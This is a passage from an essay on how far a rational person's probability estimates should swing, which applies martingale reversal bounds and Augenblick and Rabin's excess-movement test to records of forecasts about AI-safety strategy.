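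A third argument uses the fact that a rational person's expected future movement is never more than 0.25, however much her belief has already moved. Suppose more than 5% of streams went above 4. A single step adds at most 1, so each of these streams must at some point have had a total between 2 and 3, with at least 1 still to come. At most a quarter of the streams that reach that point can add another 1, so more than 20% of all streams must have reached 2. The average would then be at least 0.4, which exceeds the 0.25 limit. The cutoff that no more than 5% of streams exceed is therefore at most 4, and a more complicated version of the argument lowers it to about 2.07. Based on numerical work, Augenblick and Rabin believe the true cutoff is about 1.31, but they have not proved it. General theorems about martingales had given much higher cutoffs, first 3,600 and later 1,087, because they did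 not use the fact that beliefs stay between 0 and 1.

The belief stream 0.5, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 has a movement of 1.53, because the first step adds 0.09 and the other four add 0.36 each. That is about six times the average for a belief that starts at 0.5. It is above the conjectured cutoff but below all the proven cutoffs. The reversal bound is much stricter, giving four reversals at 80% confidence a probability of at most 1 in 256.

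If this stream kept swinging, the reversal bound would fall below 5% at the third swing. Total movement would pass 1.31 at the fourth swing, 2.07 at the sixth, 2.69 at the eighth and 5 at the fourteenth. The movement cutoffs take more swings to reach because they allow for the worst possible kind of evidence. If the evidence is known to be a long series of independent reports, each with a 3/4 chance of being right, the cutoff in Augenblick and Rabin's simulations is about 0.65, and only 0.2% of streams reach 1.31.

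Counting reversals has an even greater advantage when the swings are small. Twenty reversals between 55% and 45% have a probability of at most 1.8%, but each adds only 0.01 to movement. The total is about 0.2, which is less than a rational person should expect over the whole life of a belief that starts at 50%. Unlike total movement, however, the count depends on which levels the observer picks. The observer should pick them before looking at the stream, because someone who picks them after seeing where it turned will find improbable patterns in many rational streams.

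There is no matching cutoff for too little movement. For example, a politician might be certain to win unless he makes a gaffe, and have a 50% chance of getting through a very long campaign without one. If he does, an observer's belief that he will win climbs from 50% to 100% in tiny daily steps, with a total movement of almost zero. This happens half the time, so a single belief stream with little movement is no evidence of stubbornness.

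### What expected reversals imply for confidence now

The bound also works in the other direction. Suppose a person favours some verdict and thinks there is a probability f that further thought will take her belief across one half. In the futures where it does, she will at some point consider the verdict at least 50% likely to be wrong. Those futures therefore contribute at least f/2 to the probability that it is wrong, and her confidence now can be at most

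1 − f/2.

If a rational reasoner gives a reversal a 20% chance, she can be no more than 90% sure today. A 50% chance of a reversal limits her to 75%, and an 80% chance to 60%. If she is certain of a reversal, she should already be at 50%.

The limit on her current confidence is tighter if she expects her belief to fall well past the crossing point. If her belief has probability f of falling to c, her confidence now can be at most 1 − f(1 − c). For example, if she has an even chance of falling to 20%, she can be at most 60% confident now.

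Bostrom saw no clear reason to think that his nanotechnology ladder had ended. Someone who thinks the next argument has an 80% chance of reversing the verdict again can be at most 60% confident in the verdict at the seventh rung. If she thinks there is a 50% chance of six more reversals, and would hold every verdict along the way with the same confidence as the current one, that confidence can be at most 53%.

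I would not call this false modesty, a reader might say, but it seems to leave no room for conviction.

A rational reasoner can still hold a firm view, but only if she has grounds to expect it to last. She might have searched hard for counterarguments and found that the recent ones hardly moved her, or she might have a good record on that kind of question.

A rational reasoner's probability has at most an even chance of ever doubling, which sets a similar limit on small probabilities. Carlsmith reports that on some days he cannot see how AI development goes well, while on others the argument for catastrophe strikes him as suspiciously specific. If he expects many pessimistic days, he should be wary of giving catastrophe a very low probability on a day when he doubts the argument.

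He also mentions an explanation that the researcher Katja Grace suggested to him. People can hold only part of their evidence in mind at once, and which part varies from day to day. If that is right, a person's estimate can swing without her learning anything new, and no single day's estimate reflects all her evidence. The remedy is much the same. She should report something closer to the average of her good and bad days, which will move less than her daily estimates.

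### Many small flips near one half

Augenblick and Rabin describe an election that shows how often a rational verdict can change. Mr H and Mrs L take turns campaigning, and the first to make a gaffe loses. Each has the same small probability φ of making one on their turn, and the campaign has no time limit.

Let h be the probability that Mr H wins when it is his turn. He must first avoid a gaffe, which has probability 1 − φ. Then it is Mrs L's turn, she is in the position he was in, and he wins with probability 1 − h. So h = (1 − φ)(1 − h), which gives

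h = (1 − φ)/(2 − φ).

Mr H's chance of winning is always below one half on his own turn and above one half on Mrs L's, so every turn without a gaffe changes the favourite. If φ, the chance of a gaffe on each turn, is 1/4, an observer's belief that Mr H will win alternates between 3/7 and 4/7, or about 43% and 57%. If φ is 1/1000, it alternates between 49.975% and 50.025%. The chance of a hundred turns without a gaffe is then over 90%, so a perfectly rational observer will probably change her verdict a hundred times in a row. The expected number of flips before the first gaffe is 999. A hundred flips add only 0.000025 to her belief movement.

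This "double gaffe" process also reaches the reversal bound exactly. If the chance of a gaffe on each turn is 75% and the rest of the election is unchanged, the belief alternates between 20% and 80%, and each further reversal has a probability of exactly 1/4. A committee that reversed its view of a policy a hundred times could therefore be reasoning perfectly, if it considered the question practically a toss-up throughout.

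### Why beliefs must settle

If the chance of a gaffe is the same on every turn, somebody eventually makes one and the flips stop. But the flips can go on forever if they keep getting smaller. Suppose the chance of a gaffe is 1/1000 on the first turn and halves on every turn after that, and that if nobody ever makes one, a coin toss whose result is never revealed decides the winner. The candidate whose turn it is remains the slight underdog, so the favourite changes on every turn. The probabilities of a gaffe add up to 1/500, so there is at least a 99.8% chance that nobody ever makes one and the favourite keeps changing forever.

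Leike and Hutter construct more general martingales of this kind, which oscillate forever with high probability but by shrinking amounts. They use these martingales to show a weakness in minimum description length, a method of choosing between scientific models that picks the one allowing the shortest combined description of itself and the data. In some cases the method will probably switch between two models forever, because it reports only which model is ahead and not how narrow the lead is. A person who reports only "helps" or "harms" can keep reversing for the same reason.

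The probability itself has to settle down, by the martingale convergence theorem. The limits on crossings explain why. If a belief never settled, it would cross some fixed gap, such as the one between 40% and 41%, infinitely often. Doob's inequality makes the expected number of crossings finite for every gap, so the probability of infinitely many is zero. The limit on total movement is not enough to prove convergence, because that limit alone would allow a belief to wander up and down forever in smaller and smaller steps whose squares had a finite sum.

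A belief can settle without reaching certainty. In the election without a gaffe, the belief converges to one half and stays there because the coin toss remains hidden. Some questions about the far future may be similar, because the evidence runs out long before it can answer them. A rational person would then end up at a stable 55% or 60%, and further arguments would barely move her.

The theorem sets no deadline for this, so a person whose verdict has already reversed several times can always say she is still at an early stage. But the reversal bound covers the belief's entire future, so someone who is 80% sure today should expect at most a third of a reversal in all the years to come. If she has been reversing about once a year at that level of confidence, and sees no reason to expect this to stop, her 80% is not justified.

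## Why estimates of net value can reverse more often

The limits so far apply to probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 1. Most judgments about strategy depend instead on an estimate of net value, and the good or harm an action might do has no obvious maximum. Suppose a funder's estimate for a grant has gone from +5 to −5 and back ten times. Whether her reasoning is unsteady depends on how large the good or harm could have turned out to be.

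### Any sequence of estimates can be likely

Augenblick and Rabin prove that if outcomes have no limit, any sequence of expected values, however volatile, can occur with a probability as close to 100% as we like. Their example is an estimate that bounces between 0.01 and 0.99 a hundred times. If the outcome can only be 0 or 1, the estimate is a probability, and each bounce has at most a 1 in 99 chance. If the outcome can be −1,000 or 1,000, the chance of all hundred bounces can be about 91%.

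We can build such a process by picking one outcome far above every estimate in the sequence and another far below. Whenever the sequence goes down, the evidence either produces that small fall or reveals that the high outcome is true. Whenever it goes up, the evidence either produces that small rise or reveals that the low outcome is true. At each step, the small chance of a very large move balances the likely small move in the opposite direction, so the estimate remains a martingale.

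For a fall from +5 to −5 with a high outcome of V, the probability q of the fall must satisfy

5 = −5q + V(1 − q),

which gives q = (V − 5)/(V + 5). This is 90.5% if V is 100, 99% if V is 1,000, and 99.999% if V is a million. With a low outcome of −V, a rise from −5 to +5 has the same probability. If the stakes are a million either way, an estimate can flip a hundred times in a row with a probability of 99.9%, and every flip is correct. It is the election between Mr H and Mrs L again, with far more riding on the result.

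So we can't tell whether an estimate has moved suspiciously far until we know the scale. The same is true of other quantities without a natural maximum, such as the year someone expects advanced AI to arrive.

### The variance budget

What supplies the scale is the variance, the squared error that a person should expect from her current estimate. Augenblick and Rabin show that for a rational reasoner, over any period,

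expected sum of squared changes in the estimate = expected fall in variance.

The rule for probabilities is a special case, in which the variance is p(1 − p). A probability therefore determines the variance, whereas an estimate of +5 is compatible with any variance. As with probabilities, if the truth eventually becomes known, the expected total movement of the estimate equals the initial variance.

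Suppose an intervention will turn out to be worth either +100 or −100. An estimate of +5 implies a 52.5% chance of the good outcome and a variance of 10,000 − 25 = 9,975. For a Bayesian, this variance equals the expected sum of squared changes in the estimate by the time the outcome is known. A flip from +5 to −5 is a squared change of 100, so it would take about a hundred such flips to reach that sum. At +60, the variance is only 6,400, and a single flip to −60 is a squared change of 14,400, more than twice the expected sum.

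Even at ±5, though, a rational person should expect far fewer than a hundred flips. If the estimate keeps flipping until the truth comes out, the last change is a jump of 95 points, which accounts for 9,025 (95 squared) of the expected movement. That leaves an average of 950 for the flips, enough for nine and a half of them. The probability of reaching a hundred is about 1 in 22,000.

A version of Aldous's betting argument gives the general limit. Imagine a market in which the price of a contract always equals the estimate, and the contract finally pays whatever the intervention turns out to be worth. A trader buys whenever the price is at −e or lower and bets against the contract whenever it is at +e or higher. Each flip earns her at least 2e. Her final bet can lose at most the size of the outcome, ignoring its sign, minus e. Since fair bets break even on average, and writing A for the average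 size of the outcome,

expected number of flips between +e and −e ≤ (A − e)/2e.

For an intervention worth +100 or −100, this gives the last column below. The fourth column divides the variance by the belief movement one flip requires.

| Estimate flips between | Chance of good at the higher value | Cost of a flip | Flips that fit the variance | Most flips to expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1 | 50.5% | 4 | 2,500 | 49.5 |
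| +5 and −5 | 52.5% | 100 | 100 | 9.5 |
| +20 and −20 | 60% | 1,600 | 6 | 2 |
| +60 and −60 | 80% | 14,400 | 0.4 | 0.33 |

When only two outcomes are possible, the estimate is a probability on a different scale, so the last column matches the reversal bound. A person could expect about a hundred flips between +5 and −5 only if the possible outcomes were around ±1,000.

*Doob's upcrossing estimate*, in the computer-checked mathematics library Mathlib, proves Doob's inequality in much the same way. The inequality's limit also depends on average outcomes, not on the largest possible one.

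This matters when extreme outcomes are possible but unlikely. If the intervention has a 1% chance of being worth ±10,000 instead of ±100, with both signs still about equally likely, the variance rises a hundredfold, to about a million, which would allow ten thousand flips at ±5. But the average size of the outcome only about doubles, from 100 to 199, and the expected number of flips rises from 9.5 to 19.4. Counting reversals is therefore a much more useful check than adding up squared changes for questions with long tails.

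### What the sign says about an AI intervention

Some people who work on AI safety, which aims to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, think such work could easily make things worse. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026) quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who puts the odds of doing good rather than harm at "worse than 51/49". Karnofsky expects the chance of good to approach one half as people take more considerations into account. He still thinks AI safety is a great cause and works on it.

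One of his reasons, also quoted in *A brief list*, is that almost anything a person does in AI affects policy. Even purely technical research changes how hard policymakers think the problem is, which can make policy better or worse. In *Quotes*, a collection of remarks on how AI safety work could backfire, he adds that he worries about both AIs and the wrong humans taking over the world, and that reducing one risk can increase the other.

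Suppose a programme will either lower or raise the risk of human extinction by five percentage points, and the chance that it lowers the risk is 51%. Its estimated net value is then a 0.1-point reduction in risk. With eight billion people alive, that is eight million lives saved in expectation, which is a strong reason to run the programme. But the estimate is only 2% of the possible gain or loss, so a rational person could expect its sign to change as many as two dozen times.

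So listeners learn almost nothing about such a programme from being told "we now think this does harm". Reporting "+0.1, give or take 5" lets them judge how seriously to take the sign. It also makes clear that two people with estimates of +0.1 and −0.1 hardly disagree, although they would be on opposite sides of a public debate.

### How thresholds magnify small changes

Decisions are often all or nothing. A foundation that funds every project with a positive estimate will fund a project at +1 and reject it at −1, even if the true value could be as low as −100 or as high as +100. The threshold can also be above zero. If a foundation could do 20 units of good by spending the money elsewhere, a change in the estimate from 20.5 to 19.5 reverses its decision even though the project still looks beneficial. Someone who sees only the decisions can't tell these small changes from a swing from +60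 to −60.

Being on the wrong side of a threshold does little harm when the estimate is close to it. A foundation that refuses a project at +1 gives up one expected unit of good. Most of the damage comes from repeatedly hiring and dismissing staff. A foundation can avoid much of this by using two thresholds, such as starting a programme only when the estimate reaches +20 and stopping only when it falls to −20. For an intervention worth either +100 or −100, this reduces the maximum expected number of changes of course to 2, compared with 49.5 for thresholds at +1 and −1.

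People also overreact to small amounts of evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports an experiment in which 500 people saw evidence of sixteen different strengths and treated very weak evidence as if it were twice as strong as it was. Someone who does this with arguments will cross a nearby threshold too often. Her flips may still be too small and too few to break any of these limits, so staying within them near zero is weak evidence of good reasoning.

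### Does this make the test useless for strategy?

Nobody knows the full range of outcomes for a decision that might affect the whole future of humanity. A critic could therefore say that the test can never show that a strategist's estimate has moved too much, because the strategist can always reply that the stakes are large enough to explain the movement.

She can reply that a swing from +60 to −60 is small compared with the possible good and harm. But if the good and harm are about equally large, she was never much more than 50% sure that the action did good, so she cannot also have been 80% sure at each reversal. If one is much larger than the other, the probability of doing good can be far from 50% while the estimate of net value is near zero, so it is best to ask for both numbers and test the probability separately.

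She also needs enormous stakes on both sides. If the upside is unlimited but the worst possible harm is 100, a fall from +5 to −5 can be practically certain, because a tiny chance of a gigantic success balances it. But only the risk of a drop to −100 can balance a rise from −5 to +5, so the probability of that rise is still at most 90.5%, and the expected number of flips is at most 20. A strategist who has flipped far more than 20 times has to argue that the harm could be much worse than 100, however good the best case is.

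When there are limits on both sides, Augenblick and Rabin have a version of the budget that needs nothing else. For an estimate v and outcomes between a minimum and a maximum,

expected movement ≤ (maximum − v) × (v − minimum).

Some quantities have natural limits of this kind. For example, no intervention can change the probability of extinction by more than 100 percentage points. That limit is far too wide for most real projects, since it would allow an estimate to flip between +0.01 and −0.01 points about 5,000 times, so the person making the estimate has to supply a narrower range.

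Suppose she thinks a project could change the risk by anywhere from a 3-point reduction to a 2-point increase, and she estimates a 0.5-point reduction. Her expected movement is at most 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. A flip to a 0.5-point increase adds 1 to the movement, so this limit allows six flips. The average size of the effect gives a tighter limit. It is at most 2.5 points, reached if only the two extremes are possible, so she should expect at most (2.5 − 0.5)/1 = 2 flips. If she has already had eight, either the range was too narrow or she is overreacting to arguments.

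People usually give a range that they think is 90% likely to contain the truth, which can leave out the outcomes that contribute most of the variance. It helps to ask how bad and how good things could be in the remaining 10%, and roughly how likely those extremes are. People should also record the range before the flips happen, because it is too easy to widen it afterwards to fit them.

A range that keeps widening also suggests a reasoning error. A strategist might put the stakes at ±100, then ±200 after the next argument, then ±400, with the sign of her estimate changing each time. Any one of these revisions could be justified. But a rational reasoner's variance must fall on average, by the average squared change in her estimate, so discoveries that the stakes are larger than she thought should be offset by discoveries that they are smaller. If almost every crucial consideration raises the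 stakes, she set her first range too narrow and should expect that her current one is too narrow as well.

One can also turn the ranges into probabilities and test those. Augenblick and Lazarus (2023), in *A New Test of Excess Movement in Asset Prices*, do this for the S&P 500, an index of American shares. They use option prices to infer the market's probabilities for returns in bands five percentage points wide. They then take two neighbouring bands and follow the probability that the return ends up in the first, given that it ends up in one of the two. This turns a quantity with no fixed scale into a series of yes-or-no questions. The probabilities moved so much that in many cases no constant attitude to risk could explain it.

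For a project, the bands might be "raises the risk by more than a point", "changes it by less than a point" and "lowers it by more than a point". Movement and uncertainty reduction are each summed across the bands, and for a rational reasoner the two totals are equal on average. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) uses this kind of sum to test language models.

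Augenblick and Lazarus faced another problem that strategists share. The price of an option depends on how likely an outcome is and on how much investors would value the money if it happened. A price of 90 cents for a chance of a dollar could mean a 90% probability, or a 50% probability and a dollar worth nine times as much in that outcome as in the other. They assume that this relative value stays roughly constant, since otherwise changes in it could account for almost any swing in prices.

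A net-value estimate mixes beliefs and values in the same way. An altruist who begins to count the suffering of animals may reverse her verdict on a farming technology without changing her beliefs about its effects. If she states her ranges in physical units, such as points of extinction risk or numbers of animals, a change in her values will not appear as movement in her beliefs.

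## Running the test on a record of stated beliefs

Few people state their views on strategy as probabilities of yes-or-no propositions, so whoever runs the test must first reword them. Take the view that publishing the weights of advanced AI models, the numbers needed to run and alter them, does more harm than good. One checkable version is "In January 2036, at least three of five named judges will say that publishing weights has done more harm than good." A narrower one is "By 2036 an official inquiry will blame a published model for an attack that killed a hundred people." The first version covers the whole view, but its probability includes a guess about how the judges will decide. The second leaves less room for dispute but covers only part of the view.

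Precise wording matters even if nobody ever checks the answer, because the theorem is about the probability of one fixed claim. If in March someone counts only deaths from terrorism as harm, and in June she also counts lost jobs, her record will show movement even if she hasn't changed her mind.

The number also has to be a forecast. *More on martingale property of probabilistic forecasts*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog during the 2020 American election campaign, quotes a reader, Edward Yu, who argued that a forecaster should either allow for everything that might change before election day or say plainly that the numbers show who would win today. The test can't use a statement of which side has the better arguments at the moment, just as it can't use an opinion poll.

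### From dated probabilities to a test statistic

Suppose a person writes down her probability every three months and the record runs 70%, 80%, 55%, 30%, 60%, 75%, 65%.

| Step | Movement | Uncertainty reduction | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% → 80% | 0.0100 | 0.0500 | −0.0400 |
| 80% → 55% | 0.0625 | −0.0875 | 0.1500 |
| 55% → 30% | 0.0625 | 0.0375 | 0.0250 |
| 30% → 60% | 0.0900 | −0.0300 | 0.1200 |
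| 60% → 75% | 0.0225 | 0.0525 | −0.0300 |
| 75% → 65% | 0.0100 | −0.0400 | 0.0500 |
| Total | 0.2575 | −0.0175 | 0.2750 |

The average excess is 0.275/6, or about 0.046 per step. To judge whether that could be luck, Augenblick and Rabin divide it by its standard error of 0.029, which is the standard deviation of the six excess figures (0.071) divided by the square root of six.

Z = average excess movement / standard error

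Here Z is about 1.6. On a long enough record, a rational reasoner gets a Z above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time, so a Z of 1.6 would not count against her. But six steps are far too few for that threshold to be reliable.

Augenblick and Rabin recommend reporting the normalised excess movement alongside Z, because an excess of 0.01 per step is large if uncertainty fell by 0.01 and small if it fell by 0.25. In this record uncertainty rose slightly, so the normalised ratio would be negative and meaningless.

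These calculations don't use the answer to the question, so a strategist can test a belief about 2036 now. If the answer becomes known, it is worth adding as a final belief of 0% or 100%. If the judges decide that publishing weights did more harm, her last step goes from 65% to 100%, the total excess falls to 0.17, and the normalised figure is 0.38/0.21, or 1.8. If they decide otherwise, the excess rises to 0.47 and the normalised figure to 3.2.

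Adding the outcome exposes overconfidence in someone who never changes her mind, because without it her record shows no movement and therefore no excess. It can also change the normalised figure a good deal. For a large set of human forecasts, Augenblick and Rabin got 1.20 with the outcomes and 1.32 without them, because leaving them out cut the average uncertainty reduction by more than half.

### How long a record has to be

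The 1.96 threshold relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent quantities follow a bell curve. Having many steps does not guarantee that the theorem applies. In the earlier example, a politician has an even chance of getting through his campaign without a gaffe. If the campaign lasts 100 days and he succeeds, a rational observer's belief rises from 50% in a hundred tiny steps, with a total movement of less than 0.003. Each step has an excess of zero or slightly below. Her Z is about −13, which looks like overwhelming evidence of irrationality, but half of all rational observers would get the same result.

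Augenblick and Rabin therefore set a minimum of 3 for total movement instead. They simulated more than 300,000 mixtures of steps that a rational reasoner could produce and counted how often a test with a nominal 5% error rate wrongly classified the reasoner as irrational. The real error rate was below 10% for 73% of the mixtures with a minimum of 0.5, and for 97% with a minimum of 3. They call the choice of 3 arbitrary, and some extreme mixtures caused problems even above 5. In another of their simulations, where every piece of evidence was 95% reliable, the test wrongly rejected rational reasoners in 15% of samples of thirty belief streams, even though thirty streams that start at 50% have an expected total movement of 7.5, which is above the minimum.

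A swing between 80% and 20% adds 0.36, so a belief needs nine such swings to reach the minimum of 3, or 75 swings between 60% and 40%. That minimum is twelve times the movement budget of a belief that starts at 50%. If one such belief moved that much, it would already have passed the proven single-stream cutoffs, and Z would add little. Z is mainly useful for testing many questions together. For questions that have all resolved, Augenblick and Rabin suggest adding up the starting uncertainties and requiring a total of at least 3, which takes twelve questions that began at 50% or 34 that began at 10%.

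A strategist might track twelve questions, but her answers will often move together. One persuasive essay about how fast AI will improve might shift her views on export controls, published weights and research funding in the same week. If ten questions always moved in step, ten records would hold no more information than one, and a Z of 4 calculated as though they were independent would really be 4/√10, or about 1.3. Augenblick and Rabin deal with this by clustering, which allows for correlation between all the steps that belong to one person or one event. For a single person, the simplest equivalent is to add up the excess from every question in a month and treat the total as one observation, though she may then need several years of records.

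Pooling many people gives more data, but the result describes the group and is weak evidence about any one member. Opposite errors can also cancel out. Augenblick and Rabin found a set of betting prices whose total movement was close to what rational updating would produce, because overreaction early in the events offset underreaction later.

### Betting against a single record

Readers who commented on Gelman's post disagreed about whether anyone can test a single published series of forecasts. One view was that the martingale property belongs to the forecaster's model and not to the published numbers, so a forecaster who always publishes what the model implies satisfies it trivially. Others replied that predictable swings in the forecasts discredit the model, because a trader can buy low and sell high at the forecaster's own odds.

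Vovk (2023) proves in *The diachronic Bayesian* that any series of forecasts, followed by any outcomes, has some positive probability of coming from a rational forecaster who receives suitable outside information, as long as no forecast rules anything out completely. Such a record therefore can't prove irrationality, but it can provide evidence against the forecasts. Suppose a sceptic starts with one unit of money, trades at the forecaster's stated probabilities and may never go into debt. If the forecasts are right, the sceptic has at most a 1 in C chance of ever reaching C units, a limit that *Defensive forecasting* derives from an inequality of Doob's. A sceptic who reaches 20 units has evidence against the forecasts at the usual 5% level, however short the record.

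A sceptic can profit quickly from someone who swings between 80% and 20%. At 80%, the sceptic spends everything on contracts against the proposition at 20 cents each. When the belief falls to 20%, those contracts are worth 80 cents and the money has quadrupled. After k reversals the money has grown by a factor of 4^k, and the 1 in C limit becomes the reversal bound. With swings between 60% and 40%, the money grows by half each time and passes 20 times the starting amount at the eighth reversal, well before the 75 reversals required with Z.

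Staking everything is risky because a single move to certainty in the wrong direction would wipe out the sceptic's capital. A more cautious plan uses a bet whose profit equals the excess movement. Selling 2p − 1 contracts at price p and buying them back at p′ makes (2p − 1)(p − p′). The excess of a single step is never below −1/8, so a sceptic whose capital grows at each step by a factor of 1 + 4 × excess can never lose more than half of it in one step. On the record in the table, this plan turns 1 into 2.3, which is far short of 20 and only faint evidence of too much movement.

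The sceptic has to choose each bet before seeing the next report. Anyone can find a profitable set of trades afterwards.

### Noise in the reports

People do not know their own probabilities to the nearest percentage point. Suppose each report equals the real belief plus a random error that averages zero, has variance s² and is unrelated to the errors in the reports before and after it. Excess movement is (2p − 1)(p − p′), and an error e in the starting report appears in both brackets, so it adds 2e². The other effects of the errors average out, so the errors add an average of 2s² of false excess movement to each step.

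A typical error of 0.08, or eight percentage points, adds 0.0128 of false excess movement per step. Twenty such reports followed by the outcome give a false excess of 0.256, slightly more than the total movement expected of a belief that starts at 50%.

Augenblick and Rabin think ordinary amounts of noise do little harm. They simulated a reasoner who receives twenty signals, each 75% reliable, and reports her beliefs with random errors. When 95% of her reports at a belief of one half fell within a band ten points wide, the normalised figure was 1.022 instead of 1. With a twenty-point band it was 1.084. But this reasoner soon becomes nearly certain, and her errors must then shrink because a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. A strategist may stay near 50% for years. If 95% of her reports fall within the same twenty-point band, the errors add 0.0052 of movement at each step and use up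 the budget in 48 weekly reports. Reporting more often makes this worse because it adds false movement without adding real movement.

Akke and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, estimate the false movement from the record itself and subtract it. A report that is too high makes the step up to it too large and the next step down too large as well. Noise therefore gives successive changes opposite signs, and the average product of two successive changes is −s² if the real changes are uncorrelated, as they are for a rational reasoner. So

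false excess per step = −2 × average of (change × previous change).

If the result is negative, they subtract nothing. They checked the method on a simulated agent that searched for a hidden combination and updated its beliefs perfectly. They ran 300 searches and added as much random error to the agent's beliefs as they had estimated in beliefs read from language models' reasoning. The uncorrected excess was +0.0241 per step, close to the predicted 0.0250, so the perfect reasoner appeared to overreact. The corrected excess was −0.0013, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0041 to +0.0015. The method also worked when many beliefs lay close to 0 or 1, where errors cannot be purely random.

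This check shows that the correction clears people whose beliefs don't really move too much, but it can also clear people whose beliefs do. Somebody who goes back and forth between 80% and 20% has an excess of 0.36 per step, but her successive changes multiply to −0.36, so the correction subtracts 0.72 and leaves −0.36, which would suggest that her beliefs move too little. The method assumes that real changes of mind do not tend to reverse, but on a deliberation ladder, whether they do is the question being tested. Anyone who uses the correction on strategic beliefs should therefore publish the uncorrected figure as well.

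### Is a wobbling opinion noise?

A stated belief can be noisy because the person expressed her opinion badly or because the opinion itself fluctuates. *Quantifying noise in survey expectations* (Juodis and Kučinskas, 2023) gives the example of Bob, whose view of the economy depends on whether his football team won the day before. Data on stated beliefs alone cannot separate this kind of noise from reporting error. The paper measures the two together by comparing many professional inflation forecasters, treating the movements they share as news or shared mood and the rest as noise. This gives an upper limit on reporting error, but the method requires many people answering the same question, so it cannot be applied to a lone strategist.

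Augenblick and Rabin suggest that if large random fluctuations are real changes in a person's beliefs, we should conclude that she is not a Bayesian. I find this persuasive for someone who acts on her opinions. A funder who cancels a programme because she feels pessimistic does the same damage whether an argument or the weather made her feel that way, so the uncorrected figure is the one that matters to her. The correction makes more sense for a researcher who wants to know whether arguments in particular sway people too much.

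The strategist can also measure the amount to subtract directly, by answering the same question twice on one day without reading about it in between. The average squared difference between the two answers is 2s², which is exactly that amount. The measurement will be too low if she remembers her first answer, and it doesn't capture the effect of moods that last for weeks.

Another check is to add noise deliberately. *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) adds artificial errors to people's reports, with up to half the variance of the existing errors, to see whether its classification of their biases changes. The formula gives the effect of added noise on excess movement, but counts of reversals have no such formula and need a simulation. If a little added noise doubles how often a verdict flips, the verdict was not a reliable guide.

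Even tiny errors matter in a large enough sample. *Rationalizing Rational Expectations* (2020) warns that a direct test of whether beliefs are rational will reject rational people if their reports contain any error at all. The same is true of Z, so it helps to look at the size of the excess too. A very large Z with a normalised figure of 1.01 might reflect only typing errors.

The effect of rounding is less predictable. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulation, rounding to the nearest 5% gave a normalised figure of 1.001, and rounding to the nearest 10% gave 1.094. When they varied the reliability of the signals from 65% to 85%, the figure for 5% rounding ranged from 0.986 to 1.050. Very coarse rounding is much worse. If a person says "80%" whenever she leans towards yes and "20%" whenever she leans towards no, her record shows a movement of 0.36 when her belief drifts from 51% to 49%.

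### Gaps and selective records

Missing reports do not bias the test if their dates are unrelated to what the person believed. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a belief stream of 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.3, where an observer sees only the first, third and fifth values. From the first value to the fifth, the full stream has a movement of 0.18, but the observer measures 0.34. In other records the observer would measure less than the true movement, and for a rational reasoner the differences average zero. To the observer, the reasoner looks like someone who gets her news in larger batches. A person who overlooks some of the evidence also passes the test, provided she handles the rest correctly.

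It is safe to thin out a weekly record, for example by keeping one report a month, because a rational reasoner without noise has the same expected movement either way. If the weekly record shows much more movement than the monthly one, either reporting errors or real overreactions that soon fade are making her stated beliefs move back and forth.

Recording only dramatic changes of mind, however, can bias the test. Suppose a rational person is 80% sure of something and is about to read a report that will take her to 100% with probability 0.6 or to 50% with probability 0.4. The rise has an excess of −0.12 and the fall has an excess of 0.18, and weighted by their probabilities they cancel. But she may not bother to record becoming surer. If she makes an entry only when she loses confidence, every recorded step has an excess of 0.18, and she looks badly unstable despite being perfectly rational.

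Adding the outcome to the record fixes this. In the cases where she wrote nothing, the record now jumps from 80% to 100% and contributes the missing −0.12. Augenblick and Rabin note that the theorem holds for whole streams even when people choose when to disclose their beliefs, as long as each stream includes the final answer. For questions that will stay open for decades, a final report from everyone on a date fixed in advance should work in place of the outcome.

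A final entry doesn't help if the questions were selected. Someone who writes an essay called "Why I changed my mind about AI policy" does so because she changed her mind, and she writes nothing about the dozen topics on which her view stayed the same. Beliefs that people reconstruct from memory are no better, since they already know what happened next. For a record to be usable, the person has to list the questions and dates before giving the first answer.

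### Autocorrelation and calibration

An autocorrelation test is a more familiar way to look for erratic beliefs. It checks whether rises tend to follow rises or falls. Like excess movement, it relies on the martingale property, but it uses the previous change in belief to predict the next one, whereas excess movement uses how far the belief is from one half.

Augenblick and Rabin compared the two, and a simple test of whether the average change in belief is zero, on simulated reasoners with small, known faults. Each sample had 100 belief streams starting from a true probability of 50%, with signals that were 75% reliable. The table gives the share of samples in which each test found the fault.

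| Fault | Excess movement | Autocorrelation | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives new evidence 20% too much weight | 62% | 14% | 3% |
| Gives new evidence 15% too little weight | 63% | 14% | 8% |
| Gives existing belief 5% too little weight | 70% | 24% | 3% |
| Starts at 60% instead of 50% | 6% | 6% | 52% |

The excess movement test is best at detecting the first three faults because they make beliefs drift towards or away from one half, but it is still not very sensitive. With ten streams instead of 100, it detected the first fault in 10% of samples and the third in 9%, and it wrongly flagged rational reasoners in 6%, so passing the test on a short record is almost no evidence of good reasoning.

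Autocorrelation tests also depend on the time between the changes they compare. If someone overreacts to an argument and takes a month to calm down, a test that compares changes on successive days may miss the overreaction. The tests also ignore the size of the changes. They would reject the rational observer of Mr H and Mrs L whose belief alternates between 49.975% and 50.025%, and treat her exactly like somebody who alternated between 1% and 99%. An autocorrelation test is the better choice for a person who overreacts and reliably corrects herself at the next report.

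Forecasters usually judge themselves by calibration instead. A person is well calibrated if the things she calls 75% likely happen 75% of the time. Measuring calibration requires many resolved questions, which strategists seldom have. It also compares each belief only with the outcome, not with her other beliefs.

A woman hears a series of independent reports about a proposition that started at 50%. Each report has a 75% chance of being right, and she remembers only the latest, so she says 75% after every positive report and 25% after every negative one. She is perfectly calibrated, because the latest report is right three times in four. But two successive reports disagree with probability 0.375, and each disagreement changes her belief by 0.5, which adds 0.5², or 0.25, to her total movement. Over twenty further reports, her expected movement is about 1.9, seven and a half times the budget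 for the whole question, yet she ends exactly as uncertain as she was after the first report. Someone who remembered all the reports would by then be almost sure of the answer.

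## Errors of reasoning that produce too much movement

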